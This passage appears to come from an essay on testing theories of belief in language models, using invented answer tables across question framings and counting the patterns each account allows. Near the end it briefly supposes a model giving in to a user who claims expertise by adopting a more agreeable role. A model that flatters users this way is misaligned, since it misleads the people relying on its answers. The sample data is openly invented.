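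*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) looked for directions that make a model follow the prompt. A direction calculated from one kind of cue, such as a source's credibility, generally also worked on prompts with other kinds, such as cited evidence or a claim that most people agree. In a Qwen model, however, changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" hardly affected the answers, and the direction calculated from that change had little effect on any prompt.

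These results suggest that many framings act through a shared mechanism, which makes a separate store for each framing less likely. But this mechanism affects whether the model relies on its prompt or its memory, so it might control access to two separate bodies of information, which would be compatible with the storage claim. All the tests also used the same simple task about colours, so they don't show that the same direction would work for other facts.

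Pushing activations hard enough in almost any direction will disrupt a model, so both studies compared their edits with random ones. Irrelevant text is another useful comparison, since Schouten and colleagues found that it often affects a probe's readings too. Changing activations along a direction may also affect the output, for instance by making "yes" more likely, without changing the information behind it. To rule this out, we can include questions where the same change in the model's information should make it answer "no".

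### An invented data set

This example uses invented data. We test a model on three facts about people and three about the wider world, in four framings: a plain question, a rewording, an email and a quiz. We have first checked that the framing doesn't change any of the questions. We collect 50 answers for each combination of fact and framing, and mark the combination right (✓) if more than half the answers are correct and wrong (✗) otherwise.

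In the first version of the data, the errors form a block:

| Fact | Plain | Reworded | Email | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club where Oasis first played | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Einstein's year of birth | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Tom Cruise's mother | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Temperature for baking a cake | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Element two places right of manganese | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Month of New York's shortest day | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

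In the second version, they are scattered:

| Fact | Plain | Reworded | Email | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club where Oasis first played | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Einstein's year of birth | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Tom Cruise's mother | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Temperature for baking a cake | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Element two places right of manganese | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Month of New York's shortest day | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

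The model gets 18 of 24 right in both versions, or 75%, so an average score would hide the difference.

Question-relative belief alone fits neither version. Each row contains a single question, so the account predicts that every row will be entirely right or entirely wrong. But three rows are mixed in the block version, and all six are in the scattered version. The account would fit better if, for example, the model always got the question about Tom Cruise's mother wrong and the other five right.

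The block supports the fragmentation account. We can summarise all 24 results in an access table with two rows. All six facts are available in plain and reworded questions, but only the three about the wider world are available in emails and quizzes. From this table, we can predict that if we ask about another person, such as Betty Ford's husband, the model should give the right answer to a plain question and miss it in an email.

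The access table for the scattered version needs four rows, because no two framings make the same facts available. The table is then no shorter than the data, and we learn nothing from it about Betty Ford's husband. We can measure the difference by predicting that the model will miss a fact in a framing whenever it misses the other two facts from the same group in that framing. This rule correctly predicts all 24 results for the block but 18 for the scattered version, the same number we would get by predicting that the model always answers correctly.

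On a dispositional account, the block leaves the model in between believing and not believing the three facts about people, though the model fully matches the part of the profile we tested for the other three. In the scattered version, it falls slightly short of the profile for all six. These descriptions help us judge which answers to rely on and when, but either result would have fit the account equally well.

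A block like this is unlikely to be an accident. Six errors can fall in 24 boxes in 134,596 ways, and only 120 of those form a block of three facts by two framings. If every placement were equally likely, such a block would appear about once in 1,100 data sets.

But some facts and framings are harder than others, and errors will be most common where a hard fact meets a hard framing. The rates behind the ticks and crosses can help distinguish this from fragmentation. If difficulty is the explanation, the model should also be fairly unreliable on facts about people in plain questions, and somewhat worse on the other facts in emails. If the model is switching between fragments, the rates should be close to 100% on one side of the switch and close to zero on the other. Difficulty would be an even less plausible explanation if another group of facts were available only in emails and quizzes.

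### Fixing the questions and fragments in advance

Defenders of question-relative belief could still reconcile their account with the block by saying that an email raises a different question from a plain prompt, perhaps what the sender wants to hear. Fragmentation theorists could reconcile theirs with the scattered version by giving each framing its own fragment. If theorists can redraw questions or fragments freely enough, either account fits any data, so a good fit is not evidence for either.

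One way to see the cost of that freedom is to count how many patterns of ticks and crosses each account allows:

| What is fixed in advance | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Two groups of facts and two groups of framings | 2⁴ = 16 |
| Six questions, each unaffected by framing | 2⁶ = 64 |
| Two groups of framings, with each fact free to vary between them | 2¹² = 4,096 |
| Nothing: every framing is its own fragment, or every prompt its own question | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 |

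If we chose the groups before looking at the results, the block is one of the 16 patterns in the first row and is strong evidence for that version of fragmentation. The scattered version appears only in the last row, which includes every possible result.

Hoek makes a related complaint about fragmentation. When we see someone calmly sipping tea, we infer that they don't believe it is poisoned. We couldn't infer this if people often failed to act on their beliefs under conditions unrelated to what the beliefs are about. Kipper and colleagues raise a similar worry about question-relative belief. Chip knows his card code but not that it is prime, and they call it ad hoc to say that he always faces a question about sentences.

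Hoek uses a decision's payoffs to identify the question it raises, and we can identify the question a prompt raises for a language model in a similar way. Before running the test, we write a scoring rule for each prompt, stating which responses would count as correct in each possible situation. Two prompts raise different questions only if their scoring rules differ. An email asking when Einstein was born has the same rule as the plain question, so a defender of question-relative belief can't later say that the email raised a different question.

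Testing for fragments needs a different method, because we usually can't tell from a prompt which fragment it will activate. We use half of the facts to sort the framings into groups, write down the resulting access table, and then check whether the grouping holds for the other half. Norby objects that people's recall depends on many small cues. If he is right, and models are like people in this respect, the groups we find in the first half should mostly disappear in the second.

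### Can any test count against a dispositional profile?

A dispositional profile fits every row of the prediction table, even if things are fixed in advance. Schwitzgebel's account is mainly about what belief consists in, while the storage claim is about what causes the pattern. Whether Test 5 revealed one store or two, he could still say that the model's answers determine what it believes*, so it may be impossible to test his account against the storage claim.

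We can still test whether the profile is useful. Calling a cluster of dispositions a belief* helps only if the dispositions tend to occur together, so that we can predict some from others. Across a few hundred facts, we could check whether a model that reliably answers a direct question about a fact also uses it in other tasks and denies what plainly contradicts it. If success in one of these did not predict success in the others, "the model believes* this" would be a poor summary, and we would do better to report each result separately. That result would also count against attributing stored beliefs to the model, since a state that guided only one kind of response would hardly play the role of a belief.

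### Different shifts in the same model

The tests may also give different results for different framing changes. A model could fail to recall several unrelated facts when a question arrives in an email, which would suggest fragments. The same model could know a person's date of birth but be unable to name the person born on that date, however we worded the reverse question. That failure would depend on the question, as question-relative belief predicts. And if a user claims to be an expert, the model might give in because it has taken on a more agreeable role, while the information available to it stays the same.

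If we pooled these cases, their patterns would mix and could look like the scattered errors in the invented data, so we should run the tests separately for each kind of change. We could then combine the accounts, for example by letting the email determine which fragment is in use and the question determine which answers are available within it. But for six facts and two groups of framings, a combined account that lets each answer vary freely already allows 4,096 patterns, compared with 64 for an account based on questions alone. The extra freedom is worth having only if the combined account better predicts the model's answers about facts we haven't yet tested.
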